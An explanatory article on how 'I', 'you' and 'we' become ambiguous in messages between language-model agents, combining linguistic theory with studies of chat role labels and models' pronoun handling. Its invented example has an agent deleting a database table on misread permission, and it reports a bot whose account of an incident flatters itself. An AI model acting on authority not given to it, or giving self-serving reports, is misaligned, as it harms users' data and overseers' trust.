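# Unclear reference, addressee and role in messages between language-model agents

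## What makes "I", "you" and "we" unclear in messages between AI agents?

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. An agent is a language model that has instructions, tools and a task, and that acts over several steps, such as searching files, running code, sending a message and reading the answer. Two or more agents that exchange messages while working on a task form a multi-agent system. They mostly write to each other in ordinary language, which is convenient because people can read it too. But ordinary language relies on words such as "I", "you" and "we", and a reader can't tell who these words refer to without knowing who is speaking to whom.

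People talking in a room nearly always know who "I", "you" and "we" refer to. Agents often have less information, because software copies, forwards, summarises and relabels their messages. A line that was clear to its first reader may reach the third or fourth without its sender's name. An agent can then act on permission given to another agent, answer a question meant for someone else, or leave a job undone because it took "I" to mean somebody else.

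### How a multi-agent system works

Every agent starts from its instructions, in which the builder sets out the agent's job and the rules for doing it. The job or identity given there, such as buyer, seller or reviewer, is the agent's assigned role. A message history follows the instructions and holds the requests, replies and tool results that have reached the agent, along with what it has written itself. Whenever the agent has to act, the software passes the instructions and history to the model, which writes the next piece of text. Each agent normally has its own history and does not see the others'.

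An agent can observe its situation only through the text it is given and what its tools return. If the history does not show who wrote a line, the agent can only infer the author from the wording. Role labels, which are tags (system, user, assistant, tool) that mark what kind of participant a piece of text comes from, give some help. But they suit a conversation between one person and one assistant, and have no obvious place for another agent's message. Builders also often run several agents on a single model, so little besides instructions, tools and history distinguishes them.

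A direct message goes into one recipient's history, while a message on a shared channel goes into the history of every member, whether or not it concerns them. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task, delegates the pieces to other agents and collects their responses. In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, along with any context. The sender may forward earlier messages word for word or summarize them.

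In an invented example, three agents, Planner, Coder and Reviewer, share a channel with a human user and are tidying up a company's customer database. Planner draws up the steps and makes the backups, Coder carries out the changes, and Reviewer checks them. Coder and Reviewer both have permission to alter the database. Planner writes on the channel, "We agreed to drop the old table. You can go ahead once I have backed it up." Dropping a table deletes it and all its data, so misreading this message could lead to data loss.

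### A fixed rule and a shifting referent

Some words, such as "I", "you", "here", "now" and "tomorrow", make sense only once a reader knows who is taking part in an exchange, where they are and when it takes place. This dependence is called deixis. In *Lectures on Deixis*, given in 1971, Fillmore treated these words as a separate class, deictic forms. An expression's referent is the person, agent, group or thing it picks out on a given occasion.

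Philosophers call words like "I", "you" and "we" indexicals, and the most influential theory of them is David Kaplan's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry explains that Kaplan separated a word's character from its content. The character is the word's fixed rule of use, which can be represented as a function from contexts to contents. For "I", the function returns, roughly, whoever is speaking. When Mary and John both say "I am a philosopher", the sentence has the same character, but its content is ⟨Mary, being a philosopher⟩ when Mary says it and ⟨John, being a philosopher⟩ when John does, so one may be true while the other is false.

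An agent can know the rule for what "you" refers to and still be unable to tell whom the writer meant. This is ambiguity only in the loose, everyday sense. "Bank" is ambiguous in the strict sense because convention gives it a few separate meanings, while "you" has one meaning and an almost unlimited number of possible referents.

Readers need more information to apply the rule to some words than to others. Another philosopher, John Perry, distinguished a narrow context, which contains only a speaker, a time and a location, from a wide one, which also contains such things as the speaker's intentions and the participants' assumptions. A chat log with names and timestamps supplies most of a narrow context, which is enough for "I" and "today" but not for "you". "You" usually refers to the addressee, the participant the message is directed to, but the speaker's intention plausibly helps determine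 who that is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "We" refers to the speaker and some others, and English grammar does not show which others or whether they include the addressee. A reader who sees Planner's name in front of the message therefore knows who has promised the backup, but still has to work out who agreed to the deletion and who may carry it out.

Kaplan's later version of the theory allowed a context to contain several addressees, each with its own numbered pronoun ("you₁", "you₂" and so on). English has no such numbers, so Planner's "you" could mean Coder alone or Coder and Reviewer together.

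Forwarding a message can change what "I" refers to. Suppose Smith says "I am hungry" and Jones reports, "Smith said that I am hungry." Jones has repeated Smith's words exactly, but the report is false because "I" now refers to Jones. People avoid this error by changing the pronoun without noticing. Software that pastes one agent's message into another agent's history normally leaves the pronoun unchanged. It could avoid the error just as well by adding quotation marks and the original speaker's name.

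In written messages, "you" may refer to the intended recipient or to whoever is reading. In one philosophical example, Homer leaves his butler a note with the words "I am leaving you in charge of my affairs", and Homer's wife reads it. "You" still seems to refer to the butler. On a "Jesus loves you!" billboard, "you" seems to refer to whoever reads it, although not every philosopher accepts this. Both texts are written and have unexpected readers, so the medium alone does not show whom "you" refers to.

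Agents meet both uses, often in the same history. Instructions that begin "You are Reviewer" apply to whichever model reads them, like the billboard. Planner's "You can go ahead" is like Homer's note, and its addressee stays the same no matter how many agents later read a copy. Time words cause similar trouble. "Now" on a postcard means the time of writing, but in a will it can mean the time when someone reads the will out. If Planner reports that a backup "is running now", an agent that reads the message three hours later has to know that "now" refers to the time when Planner wrote it.

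### Who counts as a hearer, and who as a speaker

Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, objected that most analysis of conversation assumes two people who take turns talking and listening. Real encounters have more positions than "speaker" and "hearer". Ratified participants have an official place in the talk, whether or not they are paying attention. Other people within earshot may hear it by accident (overhearers) or on purpose (eavesdroppers). When there are three or more ratified participants, the speaker can direct a remark to one of them and leave the rest unaddressed. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, describes the relation of each person present to the utterance as a participation status.

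Receiving a message on a shared channel shows very little about the recipient's status. Planner's two sentences appear identically in every member's history. If Planner means Coder, then Coder is the addressee, Reviewer and the user are ratified participants who are not addressed, and a security program that scans the channel from outside is at most an overhearer.

A speaker also communicates with participants who aren't being addressed. The psychologist Herbert Clark and T. B. Carlson argued in *Hearers and speech acts* (1982) that a speaker in company performs two acts at once. The speaker requests, promises or permits something, which is directed at the addressee, and also informs all the participants, including the addressee, of that act. On this account, Planner gives Coder permission and, with the same words, tells Reviewer and the user that Coder has it. An agent in Reviewer's place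 makes a mistake if it concludes that it has permission too.

A hearer's position also affects how much the speaker can leave out. Clark and Murphy (1982) point out in *Audience design in meaning and reference* that speakers fit their words to particular listeners with particular knowledge, and do not expect just anyone to understand them. In an experiment reported in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), a "director" talked with two partners in succession to arrange a set of unusual figures. With the first partner, directors began with long, indefinite descriptions and moved to short, definite ones as the pair built up shared knowledge. Directors kept the short versions with the second partner if that partner had been a silent side participant in the first conversation. Otherwise, their references became less efficient, even when that partner had heard the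 whole conversation and seen the figures.

"The old table" is a short reference of this kind. An agent that helped choose the table may understand it easily, while one that joins later may not, even if it can read every earlier message. The human speakers in the experiment noticed when their partner changed and lengthened their references, but this gives no reason to assume that a language model will do the same when a new agent joins. The wording of a forwarded message is already fixed, so it can't be adapted to the new reader.

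Goffman divided the speaker's role into the animator, who produces the words, the author, who composed them, and the principal, whose position they express. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies the scheme to a story in which a woman, Ann, quotes her husband, Don. Ann is the animator because she speaks the words. Don is the author of the quoted phrase, and Ann holds him to account for it in her story. Levinson explored the scheme further in *Putting linguistics on a proper footing* (1988).

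In *Using language*, Clark (1996) describes dictating a letter for Ed to his secretary, Annie. When he says "I'll see you Saturday", Annie is listening, but "you" is Ed. Clark also describes an interpreter, David, who translates Wim's Dutch question into English for Susan as "Are you hungry?" Susan hears David's voice but has to understand that Wim is asking. An orchestrator that forwards messages is in David's position. If the forwarded copy carries only the orchestrator's name, the recipient learns who the animator is, but it needs to know who the author is to interpret "I".

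### Three uncertainties in one message

Planner's message can go wrong in three separate ways.

Referent ambiguity is uncertainty about whom or what an expression refers to. The "we" in "We agreed" could mean Planner and Coder, who may have discussed the matter in direct messages, all three agents, or Planner and the user. Only the user has authority over the data, so the deletion is authorised only if "we" includes the user. An agreement among the agents alone is just a proposal. References to things can also be unclear. "It" refers back to "the old table", and the database may well have more than one old table.

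Addressee ambiguity is uncertainty about whom a message is for. "You can go ahead" might be meant for Coder, whose job is to make the changes, but Reviewer receives the same text and has the same access rights. If Planner had clarified "we" by writing "The user and I agreed", everyone would know that the deletion had approval, but Reviewer would still not know whether to carry it out.

The third kind, role ambiguity, is uncertainty about which agent has which job. On the original channel, the backup is clearly Planner's job. But suppose the orchestrator replaces Planner halfway through and gives the task and the old messages to a new agent. The new agent may know that Planner wrote "I" but not know whether Planner will still finish the backup or whether the new agent is now responsible for it. If the orchestrator also removes the names, the new agent could think "I" refers to itself or to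 the orchestrator.

A small mistake about who "I" and "you" refer to can cause real damage, even when the instruction is sound and its wording arrives intact. Suppose Coder forwards Planner's message to Reviewer for a second opinion, and the software shows Coder as the sender. Reviewer reads "I" as Coder and looks in Coder's log for a backup. It finds one from that morning, but it is a backup of the program code. Reviewer takes the condition as met, reads "you" as itself, and deletes the table before Planner has started to back up the data.

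### What face-to-face talk has and agents' messages lack

People use the same vague pronouns all day and seldom delete anything by mistake because of them, partly because they can see each other. Goffman notes that speakers often show whom they are addressing by visual cues alone, although they can also use the person's name. In an example he takes from classroom notes by Jenny Cook-Gumperz and John Gumperz, a teacher tells a group of first-graders to listen, explains that they will all go to assembly at ten o'clock, and then says to one child, "Don't wiggle your legs." Anyone in the room could have seen and heard the change of addressee, but it is lost in a transcript, where the sentences run together.

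Agents work from the transcript. Clark, drawing on earlier work with Susan Brennan, lists ten features of face-to-face conversation. Four concern its immediacy: the participants share surroundings, see each other, hear each other, and perceive each other's actions without delay. Writing lacks all four. In most written settings, people also can't produce and receive language at the same time, so they can't interrupt or say "uh huh" to show they understand. An agent typically gets Planner's message whole, so it can't break in after "We agreed" to ask who agreed.

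Turn-taking is a weaker guide to who "you" refers to in agent messages than in face-to-face conversation. In conversation, the speaker usually looks at the person expected to answer, so getting the next turn is a sign of being addressed. In many multi-agent systems, the software decides which agent writes next, sometimes in a fixed order. Reviewer may get a turn after Planner's message only because Reviewer is next on the list.

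One advantage of writing is that it lasts. Clark points out that writers can revise before they send and readers can go back and check. An agent can do the same if its history still contains the earlier discussion with the right names attached.

The other main safeguard in conversation is repair, where someone quickly corrects a misunderstanding, for example by asking "Who, me?" or "Which one?" *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research by Dingemanse and colleagues that found people initiate repair about once every 1.4 minutes, in similar forms across widely separated languages. At that rate, people can correct a misread pronoun before it does much harm. Abbaschian also cites evidence that people are less likely to initiate repair when they know they are addressing an artificial agent, so the human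 user on Planner's channel may not be much of a safeguard.

Abbaschian goes further and claims that an AI system in the chain cannot notice that it has misread a message, which is too strong as a general rule. An agent can ask "Do you mean me?" if its instructions allow the question and something in the text prompts it. But often nothing in a misread message does. Reviewer found a sender, a backup and a permission, so nothing seemed to be missing. Abbaschian illustrates the consequence with an imagined chain of four exchanges, in which an AI assistant settles an unstated point in a government message one way and nobody downstream learns that there was a choice. Because the chain is imagined and Abbaschian's own analysis covers only exchanges between two parties, neither shows how often such errors survive in longer chains of agents.

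## Who counts as "we"?

Planner's "We agreed to drop the old table" authorises the deletion only if "we" includes the user. Many languages make it clearer than English does who "we" includes, because they have two words for it. The inclusive word refers to the speaker and the addressee, with or without other people. The exclusive word refers to the speaker and others but not the addressee. Linguists call this distinction clusivity.

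### Languages with two words for "we"

Tok Pisin, a creole language of Papua New Guinea, takes much of its vocabulary from English, so an English reader can see how its pronouns are formed. "Mi" means "I". The inclusive "yumi" joins the words for "you" and "me", and the exclusive "mipela" adds a plural ending to "mi". A speaker who says "yumi go" expects the listener to come along, while one who says "mipela go" is leaving with other people. Hokkien, a Chinese language, has inclusive "lán" and exclusive "goán", and Malay has "kita" and "kami". A translator who puts Planner's message into Malay has to decide whether the addressee was part of the agreement, which the English doesn't show.

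Classical grammar had no category for the distinction between inclusive and exclusive "we", because no language in or around Europe makes it except a few in the Caucasus. The Dominican friar Domingo de Santo Tomás first described it in his 1560 grammar of Quechua, the language of the Incas in Peru.

Outside Europe, clusivity is common. *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Independent Pronouns*, Cysouw's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, classifies 200 languages. Of these, 63 have separate inclusive and exclusive pronouns. Another five have a special inclusive pronoun but use the word for "I" as the exclusive, which brings the total to 68, or 34%. English belongs with the 120 languages that have a single "we" for both readings. Ten languages use the same word for "I" and "we", and two have no dedicated "we". In one of these, Pirahã, spoken in Brazil, a speaker who means "we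 will go" has to list the members, as in "you and I will go".

Verbs can mark the distinction too. In Cysouw's *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Verbal Inflection*, 30 of 200 languages have separate inclusive and exclusive verb forms, and nine mark only the inclusive. Pronouns and verbs mark the distinction differently in about a tenth of the languages. Ngiti, a language of the Democratic Republic of Congo, has different pronouns for "I" and exclusive "we" but uses the same verb prefix for both.

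Creoles make the distinction less often than other languages do. Haspelmath and Michaelis, in *Inclusive/exclusive distinction in independent personal pronouns*, find it in only nine of 76 pidgins, creoles and similar languages, so Tok Pisin is unusual in having it. Even closely related varieties can differ. According to LingConLab's *Inclusive exclusive distinction in personal pronouns*, speakers of Rutul, a language of the Caucasus, use two words for "we" in the village of Khnov, but in Kina they use "je" for both the "us" in "You haven't seen us" and the "we" in "We are all humans".

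Speakers can also stop making the distinction. In informal Indonesian around Jakarta, people now use "kita" for both readings and rarely say "kami". Most Mandarin speakers use "wǒmen" for both, and the inclusive "zánmen" is common only in the north. People evidently manage without the distinction, so its absence from English can't by itself explain why an agent misreads "we".

A language could make a similar distinction for "you", with one word for only the people being addressed and another for the addressee plus someone not being addressed. Planner might tell Coder "You missed a step" and mean Coder alone, or Coder and an absent Reviewer. There are dozens of undisputed examples of languages with separate words for "we", but linguists disagree about whether any spoken language has them for "you". Bernard Comrie has reported that some do, while John Henderson has argued that the distinction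 is too complex for people to process. Horst Simon reviewed the reported cases in 2005 and concluded that they rested on mistaken analyses.

### How many groups "we" can refer to

Suppose n participants share a channel and one of them says "we". The speaker is in the group, and each of the other n − 1 participants, including the addressee, may be in it or outside it. This gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. One of them contains only the speaker, so "we" could refer to any of 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 groups.

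In a group of n, an inclusive "we" refers to the speaker, the addressee and any or none of the n − 2 others, so it has 2ⁿ⁻² possible referents. An exclusive "we" leaves out the addressee and must include at least one of the others, so it has 2ⁿ⁻² − 1.

Planner's channel has four participants. If Planner is writing to Coder, "we" has seven possible referents. Four are inclusive, meaning they include Coder, and three are exclusive. The table also shows how Lavukaleve, a language of the Solomon Islands, would divide them. According to Cysouw, Lavukaleve has four words for "we", because it/separates groups of two from larger ones as well as inclusive from exclusive.

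| Who agreed | Reading, with Coder as addressee | Lavukaleve word | Did the user agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and Coder | Inclusive | mel | No |
| Planner, Coder and Reviewer | Inclusive | me | No |
| Planner, Coder and the user | Inclusive | me | Yes |
| All four | Inclusive | me | Yes |
| Planner and Reviewer | Exclusive | el | No |
| Planner and the user | Exclusive | el | Yes |
| Planner, Reviewer and the user | Exclusive | e | Yes |

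Marking "we" as inclusive or exclusive would narrow the possible groups but wouldn't show whether the deletion had approval, because the user belongs to two of the four inclusive groups and two of the three exclusive ones. Coder might learn little from the marking, since it can check its own history to see whether it agreed to anything. Reviewer would learn more, since it can't see Coder's direct messages.

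Words for exactly two people are clearer. "Mel" could only mean Planner and Coder, so Coder would know at once that the user had not agreed. Other languages have a word for "you and I" but no matching word for "I and one other person, but not you". Linguists call the word for "you and I" a minimal inclusive, and Southern Sierra Miwok, a language of California, has one. English speakers usually rely on the situation to show whether the "we" in "Shall we have lunch?" means two people or more.

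The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of participants. With ten participants, "we" could refer to 511 groups, and marking clusivity still leaves 256 if "we" includes the addressee or 255 if it doesn't. These counts assume that everyone in the group is on the channel, but Planner's "we" might include the rest of the company's database team. In practice, context rules out many of the groups.

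Clusivity is almost useless to a reader who doesn't know who the addressee is. Suppose Planner could be writing to Coder, Reviewer or the user. An inclusive "we" then rules out none of the seven groups, because each contains a possible addressee. An exclusive "we" rules out only the group of all four. Forwarding makes this worse. If Planner writes an inclusive "we" to Coder and the orchestrator passes the message to Reviewer under a new header, Reviewer may think the "we" includes it.

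If Planner is writing to both Coder and Reviewer, four of the seven groups contain one of them but not the other. The usual definitions of inclusive and exclusive assume a single addressee, so they don't determine which word Planner should use for those four groups.

### Reading "we" from context

English and German speakers work out from context who "we" refers to, and they often agree. Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer (2022), in *Who is we?*, studied 36 speeches in the German parliament. Two computational linguists sorted all 1,163 uses of "we", "us" and "our" into nine classes, such as the country, the government and the speaker's party. Their agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

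That figure is encouraging, but the annotators agreed most about large, familiar groups. On a score out of 100, agreement was 92 when "we" meant the country and about 91 when it meant a party. It fell to 59 for the class that contained particular individuals and combinations of groups, as in "Mrs Merkel and I, we discussed this for a long time". In messages between agents, "we" would mostly fall into this class, because it tends to refer to a few particular participants. The score of 59 is rough, however, because the class had only 20 examples.

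Rehbein and colleagues also trained a model to do the sorting. Their best version was right 51.8% of the time, against 36.6% for a rule that always chose the most frequent class for each word form. The model was small by current standards, so we can infer little from this result about what language models can do now. Its input was the surrounding paragraph, with no information about who was speaking. Rehbein and colleagues suggest adding the speaker's name and party, and whether the speaker belongs to the government.

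A person can speak for several groups, and their position affects which ones. Members of the governing parties used "we" 31 to 33 times per 1,000 words, while members of the opposition parties used it 14 to 23 times. Rehbein and colleagues attribute the difference to government members being able to speak for the government as well as for their party, parliament or country. Planner's "we" might likewise refer to the agents on the channel or to the company that runs them.

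The meaning of "we" also depends on who is being addressed. Rehbein and colleagues describe a study by Isabel Íñigo-Mora of question sessions in the British parliament, where 53.4% of the uses of "we" were exclusive and 14.5% inclusive. Opposition members never used an inclusive "we" to the government, so a listener who knew that an opposition member was addressing the government could rule out the inclusive reading. Agents that share a channel seldom have fixed opposing sides to help them interpret "we" in this way.

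### When "we" doesn't name a group

Some uses of "we" fall outside the table. A monarch may say "we" to mean only themselves. An author writing alone may use "we" to avoid sounding self-important, as in "we show below that the method works". An agent may likewise report "We have verified the backup" after working alone. A reader who takes the pronoun literally could conclude that a second agent had also checked the backup.

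"We" can also mean "you". A doctor who asks "How are we feeling today?" is asking only about the patient. If Reviewer tells Coder "We should add a test before this goes live", Reviewer may mean that Coder should add one. But Coder could take this as an offer of help and wait for Reviewer to write part of the test. Adding the speaker alone and the addressee alone to the seven groups makes nine possible referents.

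In generic uses, "we" means roughly "people" or "one". "We always back up a table before dropping it" describes a practice and doesn't mean that somebody has made the backup. Speakers can also say "we" on behalf of a party, company or nation without claiming that every member took part, so people who didn't play can truthfully say "We won the World Cup".

### Joint and separate action

Even a reader who knows who belongs to the group may not know what each member did or has to do. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) discusses an example in which three men go to a restaurant and "They ate a pizza". The paper uses it to illustrate how readers decide who "they" are, but the example also leaves open how many pizzas there were. The men may have shared one pizza (the collective reading) or eaten one each (the distributive reading).

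Some verbs allow only one reading. "We gathered on the channel" has to be collective, because one participant can't gather alone. "We fell asleep" is distributive, since each person has to fall asleep separately. "Fix", "check" and "approve" allow both, and agents need verbs like these when they divide up work.

Suppose Planner writes "We will fix it" in the channel, and everyone understands "we" as the three agents. On the distributive reading, each agent has to make a repair, so they might make the same change three times or overwrite each other's work. On the collective reading, the group has to get the repair done, but Planner hasn't assigned it to any one agent. Each could then leave the job to the others without contradicting the message. Contract lawyers address a similar problem by making signatories liable "jointly and severally", which means each is answerable for the whole debt.

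Reports about the past raise the same question. If company rules require two independent checks before a deletion, "Coder and I checked the backup" might mean that there were two checks or that the two agents did one check together. The reader knows who was involved but not whether the rule was satisfied. "We each checked the backup" would make clear that there were two checks.

Clusivity also affects whether "We will fix it" is a promise. If the "we" is exclusive, Planner is promising Coder that a group without Coder will do the work. If it is inclusive, Coder is supposed to help, so the sentence is partly a proposal or request. Coder may never have accepted the task, and Planner may have no authority to assign it. A speaker of Tok Pisin would show the difference by choosing "mipela" or "yumi", but neither word would show who does which part of the job.

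### What models do with ambiguous plurals

Research on plural pronouns in language models has mostly looked at "they" and "them". Dang and colleagues tested three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Far stronger models now exist.

The first experiments measured the probability that a model gave to each possible next word. In simple cases, the models favoured the pronoun a person would use. After "The Michelin chef prepared the dish and served", all three models strongly favoured "it", and they switched to "them" when "dish" became "dishes".

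A harder task tested which people a model treats as a group. Earlier work had shown that people are more likely to continue with "they" after a sentence about a waiter and a waitress than after one about a waiter and a customer, because the first two have similar roles. The models showed the same tendency. Qwen gave "they" a probability of 0.151 after sentences of the first kind and 0.075 after sentences of the second. Dang and colleagues did not test "we", but if the tendency carries over, a model might group two agents together more readily than an agent and a user, which would be risky on Planner's channel.

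They then turned to objects that join to form a new one. If an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" somewhere, "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now make up. People use "it" more often after "attached" than after "detached", but the models did the opposite. Qwen gave "it" a probability of 0.363 after "attached" and 0.507 after "detached". The printed results for Aya and Llama show the same pattern, but their probabilities exactly match those for the chef sentences, so at least one of the two tables probably contains a mistake.

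Dang and colleagues' most useful results for agents come from asking Aya and Qwen direct questions. When asked for all possible referents of "it", Aya consistently gave only one of the two original objects, while Qwen gave both in half of the cases. The models mentioned the combined object in only about 11% of their answers. They rarely chose "any of the above objects" when the question listed it as an option. Yet when asked whether "it" was ambiguous, both models said yes every time. They also correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of the plain sentences, so they weren't simply agreeing with the question.

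So the models could recognise an ambiguity when someone pointed it out, but otherwise they usually settled on one reading. When an agent receives "We agreed to drop the old table", normally nobody points out the ambiguity. Dang and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, who may also overlook an ambiguity until someone mentions it. People can at least ask each other afterwards, but by then an agent may already have deleted the table.

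### How often agents write "I" and "we"

Deng and Mihalcea (2025), in *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, studied the pronouns that models produce in a group. They used agents to repeat a human experiment in which leaders said "we" more often than other members, and the others said "I" more often. The simulation had 41 groups, each with one leader and three subordinates. The agents first ranked a set of items individually, then discussed the rankings for three rounds, speaking in a fixed order.

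Deng and Mihalcea tried GPT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with four prompts for setting up the agents' characters. Few combinations of model and prompt produced the human pattern. GPT-4o matched it for "I" with three of the prompts but never for "we", while GPT-4 did the reverse. In all the Llama models, leaders used "I" more, which is the opposite of the human pattern. The GPT-4o agents stopped matching the human pattern when they were given extra steps for reflection and planning. Telling agents to use certain pronouns more often did not produce the pattern either.

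The models could often identify the pattern when asked about it. Deng and Mihalcea asked them, in several wordings, whether leaders or subordinates use each kind of pronoun more. Llama 3.1 70B answered all six versions of the question about "I" correctly, but its agents didn't follow the pattern with any of the four character prompts. As with the ambiguous "it", a correct answer to a direct question did not reliably predict what the model did when the question wasn't asked.

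In agents' messages, frequent use of "we" is weak evidence that the writer is in charge or speaks for the others. The study can't show more than that, because Deng and Mihalcea counted pronouns and did not record whom each "we" referred to. An agent could use pronouns exactly as often as humans do and still confuse its readers about who had agreed to what.

### The missing test of clusivity

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether language models can tell an inclusive "we" from an exclusive one, either in translation or in messages between agents. A researcher could set up a simple translation test by writing pairs of English conversations that share a sentence containing "we". The "we" would include the addressee in one conversation and exclude the addressee in the other, and the model would have to choose correctly between "kita" (inclusive) and "kami" (exclusive)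 in Malay.

The closest study, *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025), had models rewrite English sentences step by step to follow the grammar of an invented language. The grammar has many settings, including word order, case and an on/off setting for separating inclusive from exclusive "we". The models worked on 45 sentences under nine sets of rules. After seeing four worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest average error rate, at about 15%, and GPT-4o-mini the highest, at about 68%. These averages pool all the grammatical features, so a model could score well overall and still get "we" wrong.

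Taguchi and Sproat also had a language model write and label English sentences to illustrate the two readings. The instructions explained the distinction and gave examples, such as "We need to leave now, so please get your coat" for the inclusive reading. One of the seven sentences they print is "We're going to the movies later, want to join us?", which the model labelled inclusive. That label looks wrong, because the speaker would have no reason to invite someone already in the group. The other six labels look right.

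## How does a language model tell its own words from another agent's?

An agent has to know who wrote a message to interpret "I" or "we" in it, and the writer may be the agent itself. People remember what they have said, but a language model normally has only each line's label and wording to tell it who the writer was.

### Labels in place of memory

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a developer can turn a language model into a chatbot without further training. The developer writes the opening of a script, which describes the chatbot's character and gives sample dialogue with each speaker's name before their lines. After the user types a message, the software adds a cue such as "BOT:" and the model writes what that character would plausibly say next. The model could write the user's lines just as easily. The chatbot's lines count as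 the model's own only because the software has the model continue the script after the chatbot's name and not after the user's.

Current chat models work in much the same way, but they use fixed role labels instead of characters' names, and companies train them heavily on one role. OpenAI (2024) explained that it had fine-tuned its models on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant. Anthropic trains its Claude models on conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns.

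An agent's software sends the model a list of labelled messages, which a piece of code called the chat template joins into one text with markers between the messages. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says that each label indicates who is speaking, how to interpret the text and what to write next. Text labelled "user" comes from outside and needs a response, while text labelled "assistant" is the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue.

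Nothing guarantees that the labels are true. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, explains that the service is stateless, so it normally doesn't carry a conversation over from one request to the next, although a feature still in testing can hold one for a few minutes. The guide adds that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude and that a developer can write them, for example to show the model what a good answer looks like. If someone labels the history wrongly, the model has no record to check it against.

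### One message, two labels

When two agents write to each other, each agent's history labels its own messages "assistant" and the other agent's messages "user". The software therefore has to relabel every message for the agent reading it. Suppose Planner and Coder are discussing the old table in direct messages, and it is Coder's turn to write.

| Message | Writer | Label in Coder's history | Label in Planner's history |
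|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I drop the old table now?" | Coder | assistant | user |
| "No, I have to back it up first." | Planner | user | assistant |
| "Tell me when you have finished." | Coder | assistant | user |
| "I have finished. You can go ahead." | Planner | user | assistant |

The two histories have the same words in the same order, but every label is different. If the software sends Planner's copy to both agents, Planner has no problem, but Coder now appears to have made the backup and given permission, while another party appears to be waiting to drop the table. Coder's instructions still describe it as the agent that makes the changes, which conflicts with this history. Coder might follow the instructions and drop the table, wait for the other party to do so, or tell the user that it made the backup itself.

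The final message causes another problem, because Coder's history now ends with a line labelled as its own. Developers sometimes end a history this way on purpose so that the model continues the line. In one of Anthropic's examples, the developer asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant" and supplies the start of the answer, "The answer is (", which the model completes with "C". If the last line is Planner's "You can go ahead", the model may likewise add to it instead of replying. *Best Practices for Handling Multi-Turn Conversations in LLMs* (2025), a developer's blog post, warns that several assistant messages in a row might make a model continue its own thought, but gives no measurements.

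A builder could easily miss the mistake because the shared copy is correct for one of the two agents, Planner, so testing Planner alone would not reveal it.

### No label for a third agent

Now suppose Reviewer joins the conversation and writes to Coder, "Wait until I have checked the backup." Neither Planner nor Reviewer is the assistant in Coder's history, so the software will probably label both "user", along with any human who writes. According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), every message carries exactly one role label, so the software can't add a second one to distinguish the senders.

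Anthropic's service also combines consecutive messages with the same label into a single turn. Coder may then read "You can go ahead" and "Wait until I have checked the backup" as one writer's permission with a condition attached, when two agents are disagreeing. Coder also can't tell from the label whether the permission came from Planner or the human user.

The software could put Reviewer's messages under a different label, but the label also affects how much authority a message has. Ye and colleagues explain that system instructions outrank user messages, and that a model should consider tool results without obeying them. If Reviewer's warning arrives as a system message, it has as much authority as the builder's instructions. If it arrives as a tool result, Coder may treat it only as information.

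Chat templates also differ in what they accept. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, checked every request and blocked any message that a model's template would drop, rename or reject. Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, accepts system messages anywhere in a conversation, but Qwen 3.5 accepts them only at the beginning. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a separate "developer" label, which the Qwen models lack. A builder who replaces one model with another may therefore have to relabel the agents' messages.

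A simpler solution is to write the speaker's name in the message. Google's Agent Development Kit puts "[previous_agent] said:" before one agent's output when passing it to the next, according to *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a question on Google's developer forum. The developer who posted it wanted to turn this off because the second agent was getting the same information twice. A name in the text can distinguish Planner from Reviewer where the label can't, but the model still has to match each "I" to the right name.

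### Two bots on one server

*Two bots, one confused server* describes an incident on Discord, a group chat service, in which one bot took another's name. A bot called m900 was already on the server when Julio Molina Soler added a second, Nimbus. Nimbus ignored several messages over about 48 minutes and then greeted him in Spanish. When he asked both bots to introduce themselves, m900 answered correctly, but Nimbus introduced itself as m900. It did so again after he changed the configuration. Asked why it hadn't been responding, Nimbus wrote a guide to checking "Nimbus's configuration", as if Nimbus were a different program.

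According to the post, Nimbus had no firm identity in its instructions and worked out who it was from a conversation full of m900's messages. At the start of every session, by contrast, m900 read files giving its name and platform. This explanation is plausible, but the post doesn't reproduce the text that Nimbus's model received. The software may have mislabelled m900's messages, left out the names or given Nimbus poor instructions. The two bots also ran on different software, so the identity files may not explain the difference between them.

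The last line of the post shows that m900 wrote it. The only account of the incident therefore comes from one of the two bots involved, and it makes that bot look good.

### A neutral history

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) describe a general method of relabelling. SPASM generates artificial conversations that researchers can use to train and test models. One agent, the Client, plays a person with an invented background and a problem. The other, the Responder, replies as a listener or adviser.

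The system stores the conversation without user or assistant labels. After t messages, the history is

Hₜ = ((s₁, c₁), (s₂, c₂), …, (sₜ, cₜ))

where sₖ is the speaker of message k and cₖ is its content. Before agent i writes, the software applies a function φᵢ to each speaker. The function returns SELF if the speaker is agent i and PARTNER if it is the other agent. Agent i then receives

Ψᵢ(Hₜ) = ((φᵢ(s₁), c₁), (φᵢ(s₂), c₂), …, (φᵢ(sₜ), cₜ))

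and writes its next message on the basis of this version. Luo and Laban call the operation egocentric context projection. In the exchange between Planner and Coder, the projection for Coder would mark Coder's two messages SELF and Planner's two PARTNER. The projection for Planner would do the reverse. In an ordinary chat format, SELF corresponds to "assistant" and PARTNER to "user".

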